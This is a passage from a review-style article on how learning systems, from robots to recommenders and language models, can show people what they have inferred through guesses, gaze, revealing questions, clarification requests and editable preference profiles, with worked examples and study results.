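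Everyone taught without reports first. Huang and colleagues chose this order because anyone who had already seen the guesses could have used what they learned about the character in a later round without reports. Practice may therefore explain some of the improvement, although it doesn't easily explain why only the biased learner performed better. The test of learning performance has 1,925 degrees of freedom, which suggests that it treated many measurements from each person as independent. If so, the reported p-value, below 0.0001, is too small and overstates the evidence.

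Showing the learner's confidence mattered less than the theory suggests. People taught about equally well when the character moved at a constant speed instead of one that reflected its confidence, though they tended to overestimate its grasp of the shape rule. They also found it easier to decide when to stop, possibly because a constant speed was simpler to interpret.

### Gaze as a report

One way for a real robot to show its guess without interrupting the lesson is to look at its choice. Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, tested gaze with Sophie, a virtual agent that learns to bake a cake by trial and error. People could reward Sophie's actions or click on an object to guide what it did next. In one version, Sophie looked at objects before choosing an action. People who saw this gaze gave less guidance than those who didn't when Sophie had few options, and more when it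 had many, so their help went where the agent was more uncertain. The project's summary, MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, adds that people changed how they gave rewards as they came to understand the agent better, and recommends using gaze to show the agent's next action.

Sophie acts while the person watches, but a robot learning from a demonstration watches while the person acts, so its behaviour reveals little unless it adds a signal. Huang and colleagues tested gaze as that signal with a PR2, a two-armed research robot that turned its head towards the bin it expected the person to use. Seventeen students taught it the same sorting task, again first without reports and then with them. The robot always started with a bias towards the nearest bin, the case in which reports had improved learning in the online study. The researchers wanted to see whether people would understand the gaze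 unprompted, so they didn't explain it.

Only nine of the 17 people understood that the robot's head movements showed its guesses. The others thought it was looking at where the object had come from, or nodding to acknowledge the lesson. The nine who understood gave more outer-ring examples, and their robot learned more. Their estimates of the robot's learning also improved, but only for the nearest-bin rule. The other eight showed none of these gains. Almost nobody noticed that the head moved at different speeds, which was the most informative part of the signal in the ideal teacher's calculation.

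The eight who misunderstood the gaze had the same practice and also saw the robot turn its head, so practice or the head movement is less likely to explain the gains among the nine. But the researchers didn't assign people to these groups, and someone attentive enough to interpret the gaze might also have improved faster as a teacher. Because the sample was small and included only students, Huang and colleagues treat the results as trends. They also warn that gaze may convey less in tasks with several steps or more possible actions.

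### Does the report have to be informative?

Teachers may also improve simply because the robot responds to them. In one experiment covered by the review from Dallas and colleagues, a robot changed position between demonstrations but didn't learn anything until they were all over, so its movements couldn't show what it had learned. Its teachers considered variety more important than teachers whose robot stayed still did. They also gave more varied demonstrations, and their robot performed better.

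Other studies in the review link a lack of visible progress to redundant demonstrations. In one, people gave repetitive demonstrations when the robot learned only after they had finished. When the robot learned during the session and asked for particular examples, it learned faster and people reported less mental work. It's unclear how much of the benefit came from seeing the robot's progress, because the robot was also telling people what to demonstrate.

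Huang and colleagues compared informative guesses with no guesses. They would also have needed a learner that made uninformative guesses to separate the value of the information from the effect of having a learner that responds. The distinction matters because a convincing response can mislead teachers. Dallas and colleagues warn that when a robot's gaze doesn't reflect any learning, teachers can overestimate the robot and waste effort on it.

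### Knowing when to stop

Reports could also spare people unnecessary lessons by showing when the learner has finished or stopped making progress, but there is less evidence for this benefit. In the robot study, the robot's gaze did not significantly change how many examples people gave. The nine people who understood the gaze found it easier to know when to stop, but so did the eight who didn't. Those eight also felt better able to tell what the robot knew, although their estimates were no more accurate.

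In the online study, reports did not make people significantly more likely to say it was easy to know when to stop teaching. Huang and colleagues suggest that a teacher can stop when the learner's estimated performance no longer rises. People teaching the learner with no feature for shape gave it extra lessons before they recognised that it had stopped improving. A wrong guess shows that the learner hasn't yet learned the rule, but not whether another example would help.

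## Do a learner's questions reveal what it already knows?

To learn what someone prefers, a robot can ask them to choose between two paths, but the question also gives them evidence about what the robot already knows. If both paths end at the same shelf and differ only in height, the robot appears to be sure of the shelf but not the height. That impression can be wrong, because robots usually choose questions for what they will learn from the answer, regardless of what the question suggests to the person.

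### The most informative question

In *active learning*, the learner chooses its own questions. It usually picks the one with the greatest expected *information gain*, the amount by which the answer should reduce its uncertainty:

$$I(\theta; q \mid Q) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[H(\theta \mid q, Q)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights the person has in mind, $Q$ for the question, $q$ for the answer and $H$ for entropy. The formula is the learner's current uncertainty minus its expected uncertainty after the person answers, averaged over the possible answers.

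The kitchen robot starts with probabilities of 0.40 for "low", 0.40 for "slow" and 0.20 for "indifferent". Asking for a choice between a low, slow path and a high, fast one has an expected information gain of 0.09 bits. Asking for a choice between a low, fast path and a high, slow one has an expected gain of 0.38 bits, so the robot would ask the second question.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, point out that the same quantity can be written another way:

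$$I(\theta; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(q \mid \theta, Q)\big]$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer, and the second is the person's own uncertainty when answering. The best question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give easily. An older method, designed to rule out as many hypotheses as possible, ignores the person's uncertainty. If the right speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, a robot using this method might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the method would give its highest score to a question with two identical options.

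The study compared the methods with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people using a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which was which. People found the information-gain questions easier to answer in every task, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. But a question that is easy to answer can still give a false impression of what the robot knows.

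### What the dish-stacking robot seems not to know

In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian and colleagues describe a dish-stacking robot that has learned where the dishes go but is unsure how high to carry them. If it considered only information gain, it would ask the person to compare a path that stays close to the table and stacks the dishes with one that stays high above the table and so never stacks them. The paths differ in height as clearly as possible, but to the person, the robot seems not to know that dishes should be stacked.

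To avoid this, the robot needs a model of how people interpret its questions. Habibian and colleagues assume that people take a feature that varies between the options to be uncertain, and one that stays the same to be known. They use $z^*$ for their summary of the robot's belief, the average and spread it expects for each feature. The person can't see $z^*$, but can compare any candidate $z$ with the average $\mu_Q$ and spread $\sigma_Q$ of the features in the paths on offer:

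$$P(Q \mid z) \propto e^{-\lVert (\mu_Q,\, \sigma_Q) - z \rVert^2}$$

A question is likely under this model if its options resemble what the robot would do. The person applies Bayes' rule to the last few questions and arrives at a belief $b_H$ about what the robot has learned. The robot then chooses the question that does best on a combined score:

$$Q^* = \arg\max_Q \; I(\theta; q \mid Q) + \lambda \, b_H(z^*)$$

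The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight the robot gives to the person understanding it. When $\lambda$ is zero, the robot chooses questions only for information gain, and when $\lambda$ is very high, it chooses them only for what they reveal to the person.

A simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose the robot's model already has the person's weight on stacking distance, −1, and assigns equal probability to −2 and +2 for their weight on height. A path that stays high throughout has a height of 1, but one that stacks the dishes has to come down, so its average height is at most 0.6. The robot would stack the dishes under either weight, at a height of 0 or 0.6. Its $z^*$ is therefore a stacking distance of 0 with no spread, and a height of 0.3 with a spread of 0.3. The two questions below both offer a low path that stacks the dishes, but they differ in the second path. For simplicity,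 the match is the exponential above rather than the person's full belief.

| Second path | Information gain (bits) | Match with what the robot has learned | Combined score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays high and doesn't stack | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Goes high, then comes down and stacks | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.22 |

A robot that considered only information gain would ask the first question. With $\lambda = 1$, the robot asks the second, giving up nearly half the information to avoid suggesting that it doesn't know about stacking.

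A question can also show what a robot is unsure about without teaching it anything. Habibian and colleagues describe a question that compares two paths, one that starts low and finishes high and another that starts high and finishes low. The question makes the robot look unsure about height, which it is, but both paths have the same average height, so the robot learns nothing from the answer.

Habibian and colleagues prove that if the person's preferences are fixed and their answers always match them, the information left to gain shrinks towards zero as the robot learns. Only the $\lambda$ term then matters, so the robot chooses questions only for how well they reveal what it has learned. The proof doesn't cover people who make mistakes or change their minds, as one participant in their later study did several times. It also doesn't require the robot's features to be adequate, so a robot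 can run out of informative questions without having learned the right thing.

### What people inferred from the questions

Habibian and colleagues first tested whether people could tell from a robot's questions what it already knew. Fifty people watched videos of a robot arm that was learning how high to move, how far to stay from a ball and whether to finish above a bowl. After each set of three questions, they rated how well the robot understood each preference. They correctly rated it as less sure of height when it was unsure only of height, and as less sure of both height and distance from the ball when it was unsure of both.

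A second survey of 50 people compared questions that varied height and distance from the ball at the same time against questions that varied only one of them. What people understood did not differ significantly (p = 0.66). Habibian and colleagues expect that people would find it harder to follow everything at once with more than three preferences. Both surveys used only questions chosen to be revealing, so they show that people can interpret such questions, but not that people would do worse with ordinary ones.

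The comparison used 100 simulated users, who answered 20 questions from a robot arm or a self-driving car. Questions chosen only for information gain left users no better informed about what the robot had learned than random questions did. When questions were chosen only to reveal what the robot had learned, it learned about as slowly as it did from random ones. With the combined method, the robot learned as fast as with information gain alone, and users were about as well informed as with purely revealing questions. The method worked as long as users remembered the last three questions, but not if they remembered only one. This result is partly circular, since the simulated users interpreted questions with the same model the robot used to choose them.

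Ten people then taught a real robot arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects, answering eight questions for each task and method. They rated the final learned behaviour about equally under the two methods, but found the combined questions easier to answer, more revealing and better focused on what was uncertain. The statistical tests have 78 degrees of freedom for only ten people, so they probably overstate the evidence, as do those in Huang and colleagues' online study of guesses.

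A follow-up with ten new people gives the best evidence that a question can serve as a report, because it tested whether they knew what the robot had learned. In one task, Habibian and colleagues secretly kept the robot from learning which cup to pick up, but let it learn which shelf to use and how far back to place the cup. After 12 questions chosen only for information gain, people were unsure whether it had learned any of the three. After 12 combined questions, they recognised that it had learned the shelf and the position but not the cup.

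In the other task, people could stop teaching and deploy the robot when they thought it was ready, after at most 12 questions. It was usually ready after two to four questions. People who received only information-gain questions never became confident enough to deploy it and answered all 12. With the combined questions, they typically deployed it after about six. This is clearer evidence about when to stop than Huang and colleagues found for guesses before demonstrations, although the sample was just as small.

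### Asking about a named feature

A question in words can be more specific than a pair of paths. The self-driving car designed by Basu and colleagues asked people which feature was most responsible for each choice. Ten people answered 20 of these questions and 20 ordinary comparisons. In new driving scenes, they preferred the behaviour learned from the feature questions 74% of the time. They also gave an average rating of 5.9 out of 7 to the statement that the questions made the car's workings more transparent. The list of features shows what the car can take into account but not how it currently weighs them, and the study didn't test whether people knew the weights.

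In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues have the robot name the feature it is unsure of. Their method, *ambiguity-sensitive querying*, is meant for demonstrations that don't show whether the teacher neglected a feature or considered it unimportant. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee might, for example, pass a laptop at a different distance each time. Merker and colleagues express the difference by giving each feature its own level of attention, $\beta_i$:

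$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here $\tau$ is a demonstration, $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the value of feature $i$ in it, and $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about that feature. If either $\beta_i$ or $\theta_i$ is zero, the feature has no effect on the demonstration. The robot can't determine which one is zero from the demonstrations alone.

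The robot therefore measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with the variation in demonstrations from simulated teachers who attend to the feature or ignore it. A language model removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on that distance. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives the named feature a high $\beta$ and the others a low one. For the original demonstrations, it does the reverse.

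Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm carrying a mug. All knew from the start that it should keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. In one condition the robot only asked for more demonstrations. In another it first performed a *rollout*, a run of its current behaviour. In the third it named the neglected feature. Only naming the feature improved the reward function the robot learned. Measured by the true reward, the average change was +0.021 when the robot named the feature, −0.016 after a rollout, and −0.018 when it only asked for more demonstrations.

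The advantage of explicit reports over motion depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues removed the special weighting, the named-feature condition scored −0.017, about the same as the other two. When they applied the weighting to all three conditions, the named feature kept a slight lead, but the differences were no longer significant. A robot has reason to weight demonstrations this way after telling the teacher what to focus on, but not after showing a rollout, because people often misidentified the feature it had got wrong. The sentence therefore helped mainly by giving the robot a basis for interpreting the teacher's next demonstrations.

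People who heard the named feature changed their demonstrations, concentrating on that feature and letting others vary more, in one case with more than three times the spread. But they disagreed about what the robot was asking for. Some took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to demonstrate a safe working distance and moved closer than they had before, while others moved as far away as they could. A teacher who hears only the name of a feature learns where the robot is unsure, but not which answers it is considering.

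Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce workload, which averaged 25.6 out of 100, compared with 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after a rollout. People didn't clearly prefer it either, with five choosing the named feature, five the rollout and two no guidance. Some who liked the rollout found it easier to correct a path they could see than to respond to a description.

In the follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, the sentence introduces a choice between two paths. Merker and colleagues also had the robot discard what the demonstrations suggested about the neglected feature, so that its questions would focus on that feature. This improved the learned reward about as much as the sentence did, and combining the two improved it further. The sentence also reduced average workload from about 25 to 17 out of 100.

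Directing people's attention can also keep the robot from learning other things. In simulations with one neglected feature, the sentence helped during the first few questions, but the learned behaviour then got worse. The answers concerned only the named feature, so the robot learned nothing about how to balance it against the rest. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the feature. Others found it easier to teach the robot when they knew what it was unsure of.

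The researchers supplied the right feature in the first user study, as they did in the follow-up. In the follow-up's simulations, where the robot had to find that feature itself, it sometimes mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one. It then discarded good evidence and performed worse until new answers replaced that evidence.

### When language models ask

A language model can ask about almost anything without needing a list of features. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes about which articles they liked, when stealing bread is acceptable or which email addresses a program should accept. GPT-4 either made up examples for them to judge or asked yes-or-no or open-ended questions. It then predicted their answers to new cases.

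The 388 participants were spread across the tasks and methods. In 6 of 10 comparisons, the questions produced better predictions than a paragraph the user had written. This rose to 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded speed. Many of the differences were not significant. Users generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing the paragraph. Questions could also uncover what users hadn't thought to write down. For example, one person wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

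These questions usually didn't show what the model had inferred so far. "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" could come from a model that already predicts the answer or from one that has no information about it. Questions about a specific example can be even less clear. One user was asked whether to accept an email address that contained a dot, a plus sign and a ".co.uk" ending. The user said no, but couldn't tell which of these features the question was meant to test. The answers are ambiguous too. When a user turns down an article about yoga and mental health, the model still has to infer whether the problem was yoga, health or the article's style.

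A clarifying question works as a report if it includes the model's assumption. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares the questions people and language models ask when they build with blocks from someone else's instructions. One model asked about the current orientation of the blocks, which didn't show how it had understood the instruction. Another question began "Is it correct to assume" and stated that a new block should continue along the same diagonal as an earlier one, which the instructor could confirm or correct. Human builders often showed their interpretation by placing a block and asking "like that?", which the models in the study didn't do.

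OpenAI's guidance for its models has suggested that the assistant could state an assumption for the user to correct instead of asking a trivial question, which can waste the user's time. The version quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' rules, also called for more care when a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse.

Newer methods apply information gain to language models, but they don't necessarily show the user what the model inferred. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), one prompt has a model summarise what it thinks the user's goal is before any clarification. A separate prompt has a model decide whether to ask a single concise question. The summary would make a good report, but the question needn't include any of it.

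A learner that asks more questions isn't necessarily asking about the user's goals. In a test from *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), three models had to work out a person's hidden goals. Mistral asked six questions on average, Qwen four and Gemma two, but fewer than 20% of Qwen's questions were purely about goals. The test is weak evidence of how well the questions worked, because another model played the person and often answered by listing every goal.

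An assistant can also simply answer and let the user object. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tests this with a simulated user who knows exactly what they meant. If the answer addresses the wrong meaning, the simulated user replies with a one-sentence correction. A real user can do this only if they notice the misreading. Someone who asks "Who played Annie?" and gets one actress's name may not realise that there are several film versions and that the assistant has picked one.

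Older models made this kind of silent choice almost every time. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but when asked to answer the same questions, even the models most likely to seek clarification did so only about 5% of the time. When given relevant passages from Wikipedia, the models answered more accurately but asked for clarification even less often.

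The models may have detected ambiguity less reliably than this contrast suggests, since many also labeled clear questions ambiguous. The results also don't show how often an answer revealed the model's assumption. Su and Cardie sorted responses into answers, refusals and clarifying questions, so "in the 1982 film, it was..." would count as an ordinary answer even though it shows the user which version the model assumed.

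### Errors the learner is sure of

A learner asks about what it is unsure of, so its questions are least likely to uncover a wrong belief it is confident in. Suppose the kitchen robot is 98% sure that its user wants the cup kept low, when the user actually wants it moved slowly. Asking the user to choose between a low, fast path and a high, slow one could expose the mistake, but the robot expects to gain only 0.04 bits from the answer, compared with 0.47 bits if it thought the two wishes equally likely.

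The mistaken robot may therefore stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, for example for the user's time, and prove that the robot should stop once no question is expected to provide enough information to outweigh its penalty. The robot calculates the expected information from its own belief, so if the penalty is 0.05 bits per question, the mistaken robot won't ask the one that matters.

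Poor teaching can produce this kind of confidence. In a demonstration from *Asking Smarter Questions*, a robot learned to carry a knife through a kitchen from examples in which the teacher had neglected a cat on the counter. After ten questions chosen by the standard method, its preferred paths still took the knife closer to the cat than those of a robot that had discarded the misleading evidence. Discarding that evidence requires the robot to notice which feature the teacher neglected. If a teacher happened to pass the cat at the same distance every time, the lack of variation would look like a firm preference. The filter for irrelevant features is also based on what a typical person would care about, so it could remove an unusual wish before the robot asks about it.

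Revealing questions can at least make a learner's confident mistake visible. In Habibian and colleagues' cup experiment, the robot remained unsure which cup to pick up, and its questions could show that. If it had been sure of the wrong cup, a revealing question would have shown that cup in both paths. The person might have noticed the mistake but couldn't have told the robot about it, because they could answer only that they preferred one path, preferred the other or didn't know.

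## What happens when a system states its inference after every choice?

If a system states its inference after each choice, people can correct inferences that its questions would never have covered. Suppose someone picks an action comedy over a family drama, and the system displays "You love humor intensity" and "You prefer to skip emotional depth". The person can keep the first statement and change the second. Wojtowicz and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether such reports help, with hundreds of people.

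### The inversion problem

Even a choice between options that differ in only one way can be poor evidence of what someone wants. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) defines an inversion problem as any task whose goal depends on a mental state that the behavioural data don't directly measure. Its example is a "smart" pantry that learns what its owner eats and restocks it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they used to buy only a few small bags. Because every bag gets eaten, the pantry orders more and larger ones. It accurately predicts what the owner will eat, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

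More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because even a perfect record of snacking doesn't show which snacks the owner regrets. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit of Facebook which found that, in the United States, the feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of a different race, although users said they valued both groups' posts equally. The friend-suggestion tool didn't show this pattern, probably because people think harder about whom to befriend than about what to click. One proposed remedy is to ask a few people what they want and use their answers to interpret everyone else's clicks.

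When a system states its inference, people can correct this kind of mistake, as well as confusion about which feature mattered. The pantry's owner could reply that they eat Doritos only because the chips are there.

### From a choice to a sentence

To state an inference in words, a system needs names for the things people might care about. Wojtowicz and colleagues get these names from a language model. The model reads 100 pairs of options and gives five reasons why someone might pick each one, such as a taste for slow-building tension. It then groups similar reasons and condenses them into a short list of named dimensions. The list for films has ten, including emotional depth, action intensity, suspense and family-friendly content.

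The language model next compares films on each dimension, about 30 times per film, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the results into scores. A second model represents each film as a list of 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. For each dimension, the method finds the direction in that space along which the scores rise. The preference model can then use that direction to represent the named dimension in its calculations.

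The ten film directions capture only about 15% of the variation among films, less than half of what the best ten unnamed directions could, but they predicted people's choices about as well. The method may be less suited to chatbot answers, where 15 named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation and overlapped much more. Developers would particularly like to explain reward models for such answers, but Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't test these 15 dimensions with people.

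After each choice, the system compares the chosen option with the rejected one on every dimension and displays the three largest differences as statements. The direction and size of each difference determine the statement's verb. For films, the five levels are "prefer to skip", "aren't into", "are indifferent to", "like" and "love". For moral dilemmas, they run from "downplay" to "prioritize". Some participants could only affirm or remove each statement, while others could change its level.

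Each statement reflects what the latest choice would suggest on its own, not what the system has inferred from all the choices so far. Someone who has picked nine quiet films and then one action film may read "You love action intensity".

### Combining choices and edits

The system then finds the weights $\theta$ that best fit both the choices and the edits:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; -\sum_t \log \sigma\big(\pm\, u_t^\top \theta\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2$$

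The first term is the Bradley–Terry model. $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $u_t$ lists how the two options in choice $t$ differ on each dimension, and the sign is positive if the person picked the first option. The second term keeps the weights small. The third pulls them towards $\bar\theta$, the preferences in the person's edits, with strength $\mu$.

To calculate $\bar\theta$, the system gives each level a number and averages the person's answers for each dimension over the choices where that dimension appeared. It then rescales the result to the same overall size as the weights fitted from choices alone. Removed statements and dimensions the panel never displayed both count as zero, the same as "indifferent". The edits therefore pull the weight of an undisplayed dimension towards zero, although the person never gave an opinion on it.

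The person who picked the action comedy wanted a laugh, doesn't care about action, and likes emotional films on other evenings. To keep the arithmetic simple, we'll assume the comedy is one unit higher on humor and action and one unit lower on emotional depth, and the five levels are worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. We'll also set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and $\mu$ to 2.

| Dimension | Statement | Weight from the choice alone | After affirming or removing | After changing levels |
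|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | You love it | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Action | You love it | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Emotional depth | You prefer to skip it | −0.43 | −0.11 | 0.13 |

From the choice alone, the system gives all three dimensions equal credit. A person who can only affirm or remove statements keeps the first and removes the others, which weakens the wrong conclusion about emotional depth but can't reverse it. A person who can change levels sets action to "indifferent" and emotional depth to "like", and the change to emotional depth turns its weight positive. If $\mu$ were 0.5 instead of 2, that weight would still be −0.11, so the system would predict that the person slightly prefers to avoid emotional films even after they said they like them.

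### What the edits added

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two preregistered online experiments, one with 450 people on moral dilemmas and one with 449 on films. Everyone made 20 choices. The first experiment asked which action was "more ethical or understandable", and the second asked which film the person would rather watch right now. In each experiment, a third of the participants saw no statements of what the system had inferred, a third could affirm or remove the statements, and a third could change their levels. To measure accuracy, the researchers repeatedly left out one choice and predicted it from the others.

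The table gives each gain in percentage points under two sets of values for $\lambda$ and $\mu$. The system used the "live" settings during the sessions. The researchers chose the "tuned" settings afterwards and tested them only on people whose data they hadn't used for tuning.

| Comparison | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, live | Films, tuned | Films, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 | +4.6 |
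| Adding affirmed and removed statements | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7* | +0.1* |
| Adding changed levels | +2.3 | +1.1* | +2.6 | +0.5* |

\* Not statistically significant.

The largest gains came from the named dimensions, before anyone had read a statement. But random directions are a weak comparison, and the best unnamed directions did about as well as the named ones. Naming the dimensions therefore makes the reports possible with little or no loss of accuracy, but it probably doesn't explain much of the gain.

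The edits added less, at most 4.5 points, or one more correct prediction in about 22. The gain also depended on how much the system trusted the edits. Every gain from the tuned settings shrank under other settings.

Early in a session, the model with edits predicted clearly better than the one without, but the gap narrowed as choices accumulated. This makes sense because varied choices can separate features that a single choice leaves mixed together. Statements after the first few choices are therefore likely to be more useful than statements after the last few.

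### Why people preferred summaries that predicted no better

At the end, participants who had edited statements compared two summaries of their preferences, one based only on their choices and one that also included their edits. On average, they preferred the summary with edits in both experiments and with both kinds of editing. On a six-point scale centred on zero, the preference was about twice as strong for films (averaging 1.07 and 1.37 for the two kinds of editing) as for dilemmas (0.47 and 0.64). But affirming and removing statements about films hadn't improved accuracy.

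The gap is wider than the tuned results suggest. People judged summaries the system produced with its live settings, and with those settings neither kind of editing significantly improved accuracy on films.

People may have preferred the edited summary because they helped to write it. It drew on 60 statements that they had just approved, removed or changed, so they could recognise their own answers. But they also rated the edited model's prediction as more accurate than the other model's for a new pair of options, which they had written nothing about. Each person rated only one prediction from each model, though, and saw the predicted option before judging it, which weakens this evidence.

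People's ratings of a description can also diverge from its accuracy when they haven't written anything. Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, asked 64 employees of the music service Deezer to rate 12 descriptions of their own taste, mixed with five descriptions of other people's taste. The employees rated their own descriptions higher, but those ratings were only weakly related to how well a description could pick out other songs the person had played. The ratings varied with which language model wrote the description, but hardly with how many months of listening it covered. One listener gave one model's description 7 out of 7 and two others 4, though all three were based on the same 15 tracks.

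The preselected answers may also have contributed. The panel set the initial level for each statement based on the person's choice, so someone who left every level unchanged was mostly repeating their choices in another form. That would add little to accuracy, but the summary would still contain statements they had read and accepted. Anchoring, where a displayed answer sways the judgement of the person checking it, would have a similar effect.

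Careless or uncertain edits probably explain part of the gap. Wojtowicz and colleagues simulated people who edited honestly but slipped 10% of the time, using the live settings. On dilemmas, affirming and removing raised accuracy by 3.7 points and changing levels raised it by 5.7, compared with 1.8 and 1.1 for the real participants. On films, either kind of editing added only 1.2 points even in the simulation, so the participants' editing can't be the only reason for the low gains there. The simulated conditions were also favorable, because the simulated people cared about only two or three things, all of them among the ten named dimensions.

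Predictive accuracy may be the wrong measure. The film question was about what people wanted to watch right now, whereas the statements were about what they liked in general. Someone can truthfully say they love emotional films and still pick comedies all evening. By the logic of the inversion problem, an edited summary could describe a person better without predicting their next choice better. The experiment can't show whether the edited summaries did this. A better test would be to have people watch films chosen by each model and later ask them whether they were glad they had.

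### Seeing the inference or giving more feedback?

People who edited statements both saw what the system had inferred and gave it 60 more pieces of feedback, so the experiments can't separate the effects of the two.

The accuracy comparison fits both models to the same person's choices, so it measures only what the edits add as data. If reading the statements made someone choose more carefully, both models would benefit, and the difference between them wouldn't show it. People might also have provided equally useful data if the system had shown the three dimensions with nothing selected and asked for ratings. In the earlier driving study by Basu and colleagues, a car learned better when people named the feature behind each choice, although it never told them what it had inferred.

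Separating the effects would take two more groups. One would rate the same dimensions on a blank scale, to test whether people give better answers to a stated inference than to a plain question. The other would read the statements without being able to change them, to test whether people choose differently once they can see how the system interprets them.

### Preferences stored as text

This system produces each statement by translating numbers into words, and the translation can be wrong. Another approach stores the inference itself as text, so the person can read exactly what the learner has kept.

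*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a writing assistant that works this way. When a user edits a draft, the assistant has GPT-4 write a short description of a preference that would explain the changes, such as a liking for bullet points. For each new document, it finds the descriptions from similar earlier documents, combines them into one and follows it. GPT-4 also played the user, with hidden preferences that depended on the type of document. Across 200 documents, the best versions reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that didn't learn.

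The descriptions were less reliable than the drafts. Gao and colleagues checked whether each description was closer to the right hidden preference than to those for other types of document. It was in 48–57% of cases for summaries (guessing would score 20%) and 36–49% for emails (guessing would score 25%). The version that needed the least editing on emails had the least accurate descriptions, although results varied a lot between runs. A draft can evidently suit the user even when the stored explanation is partly wrong. For film reviews, the hidden preference was for direct, concise questions and answers, but late in one run the assistant had recorded "Concise, Structured Q&A with Whimsical Clarity". A user who saw that could delete "whimsical". The researchers suggest letting users edit the descriptions but didn't test this.

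The assistant also stores the description it just used if the user barely changes a draft, because it treats that as agreement. Someone who puts up with a mediocre draft can therefore reinforce an inference they have never seen.

Recommendation services have a similar problem, since a passing interest can influence what they show for a long time. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) proposed basing recommendations entirely on a short text profile that the user can edit. According to *SteerEval* (2026), most later work found such systems about as accurate as existing ones, and the main intended benefit is that users can inspect them. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) gives the example of a user deleting a wrongly inferred dislike of a subgenre.

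However, researchers don't always have people make the edits. In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026), a language model rewrites summaries of film tastes to add or remove a genre. This method can test whether a recommender responds to an edit, but not whether people would notice which edits their profiles need.

Meta now lets Instagram and Facebook users edit such profiles. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which infers interests from recent activity and shows some of them in plain words. Users can add or remove interests. An edit overrides later inferences until the user changes it, whereas edits in the film experiment only influenced the weights.

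When 393 users rated 7,261 displayed interests, they judged about 88.5% of them accurate. In 41% of rejections, the person had viewed the content without being interested in it, and in another 29% the interest had been temporary. In most of its mistakes, the system had detected real behaviour but wrongly concluded that the person wanted more of the same, which closely matches the inversion problem.

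Users can judge only the interests they see. Guo and colleagues keep an inferred interest only if at least three events in the person's history support it. In an offline test, this filter raised the share of interests that matched a reference profile from 70% to 77%, but the system then retained only 29% of the reference profile's interests, down from 46%. Some interests rarely show up in a person's history. One of the Deezer listeners loved carioca funk and Afrobeat but rarely streamed either, mainly because they didn't know how to find good tracks. An editable profile lets that listener add tastes that their behaviour doesn't show.

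Adding interests changes what Instagram recommends. On average, users received a matching video on the same day for about 80% of the interests they added. In a randomised test, switching off the parts of the system that act on edits lowered same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points.

People's reactions to the resulting videos were mixed. They liked 11.55% of the videos that matched an interest they had declared, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations, but they also skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. The videos were not randomly assigned to these two groups. It also isn't clear which measure to trust, because viewing time may partly reflect the kind of temptation that led the pantry to a wrong inference.

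Like any report of a learner's current beliefs, a profile doesn't show which piece of feedback led to a wrong entry. Meta's system already links each inferred interest to the events that support it, and uses these links to check its inferences and find new videos. If users could also see the links, they could trace a mistake to particular videos without reading a statement after every video.

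## Can the effect of feedback be read from inside a model?

Meta's system can trace an inferred interest back to particular videos because it stores the interest as text. The neural networks behind chat assistants keep no such record for anyone to read or correct. Developers train them on thousands of comparisons between answers, and each comparison slightly changes millions of weights, the numbers that also hold everything else the network has learned. Researchers therefore have to use the data, the weights or the network's behaviour to work out what the network inferred.

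### What one comparison changes

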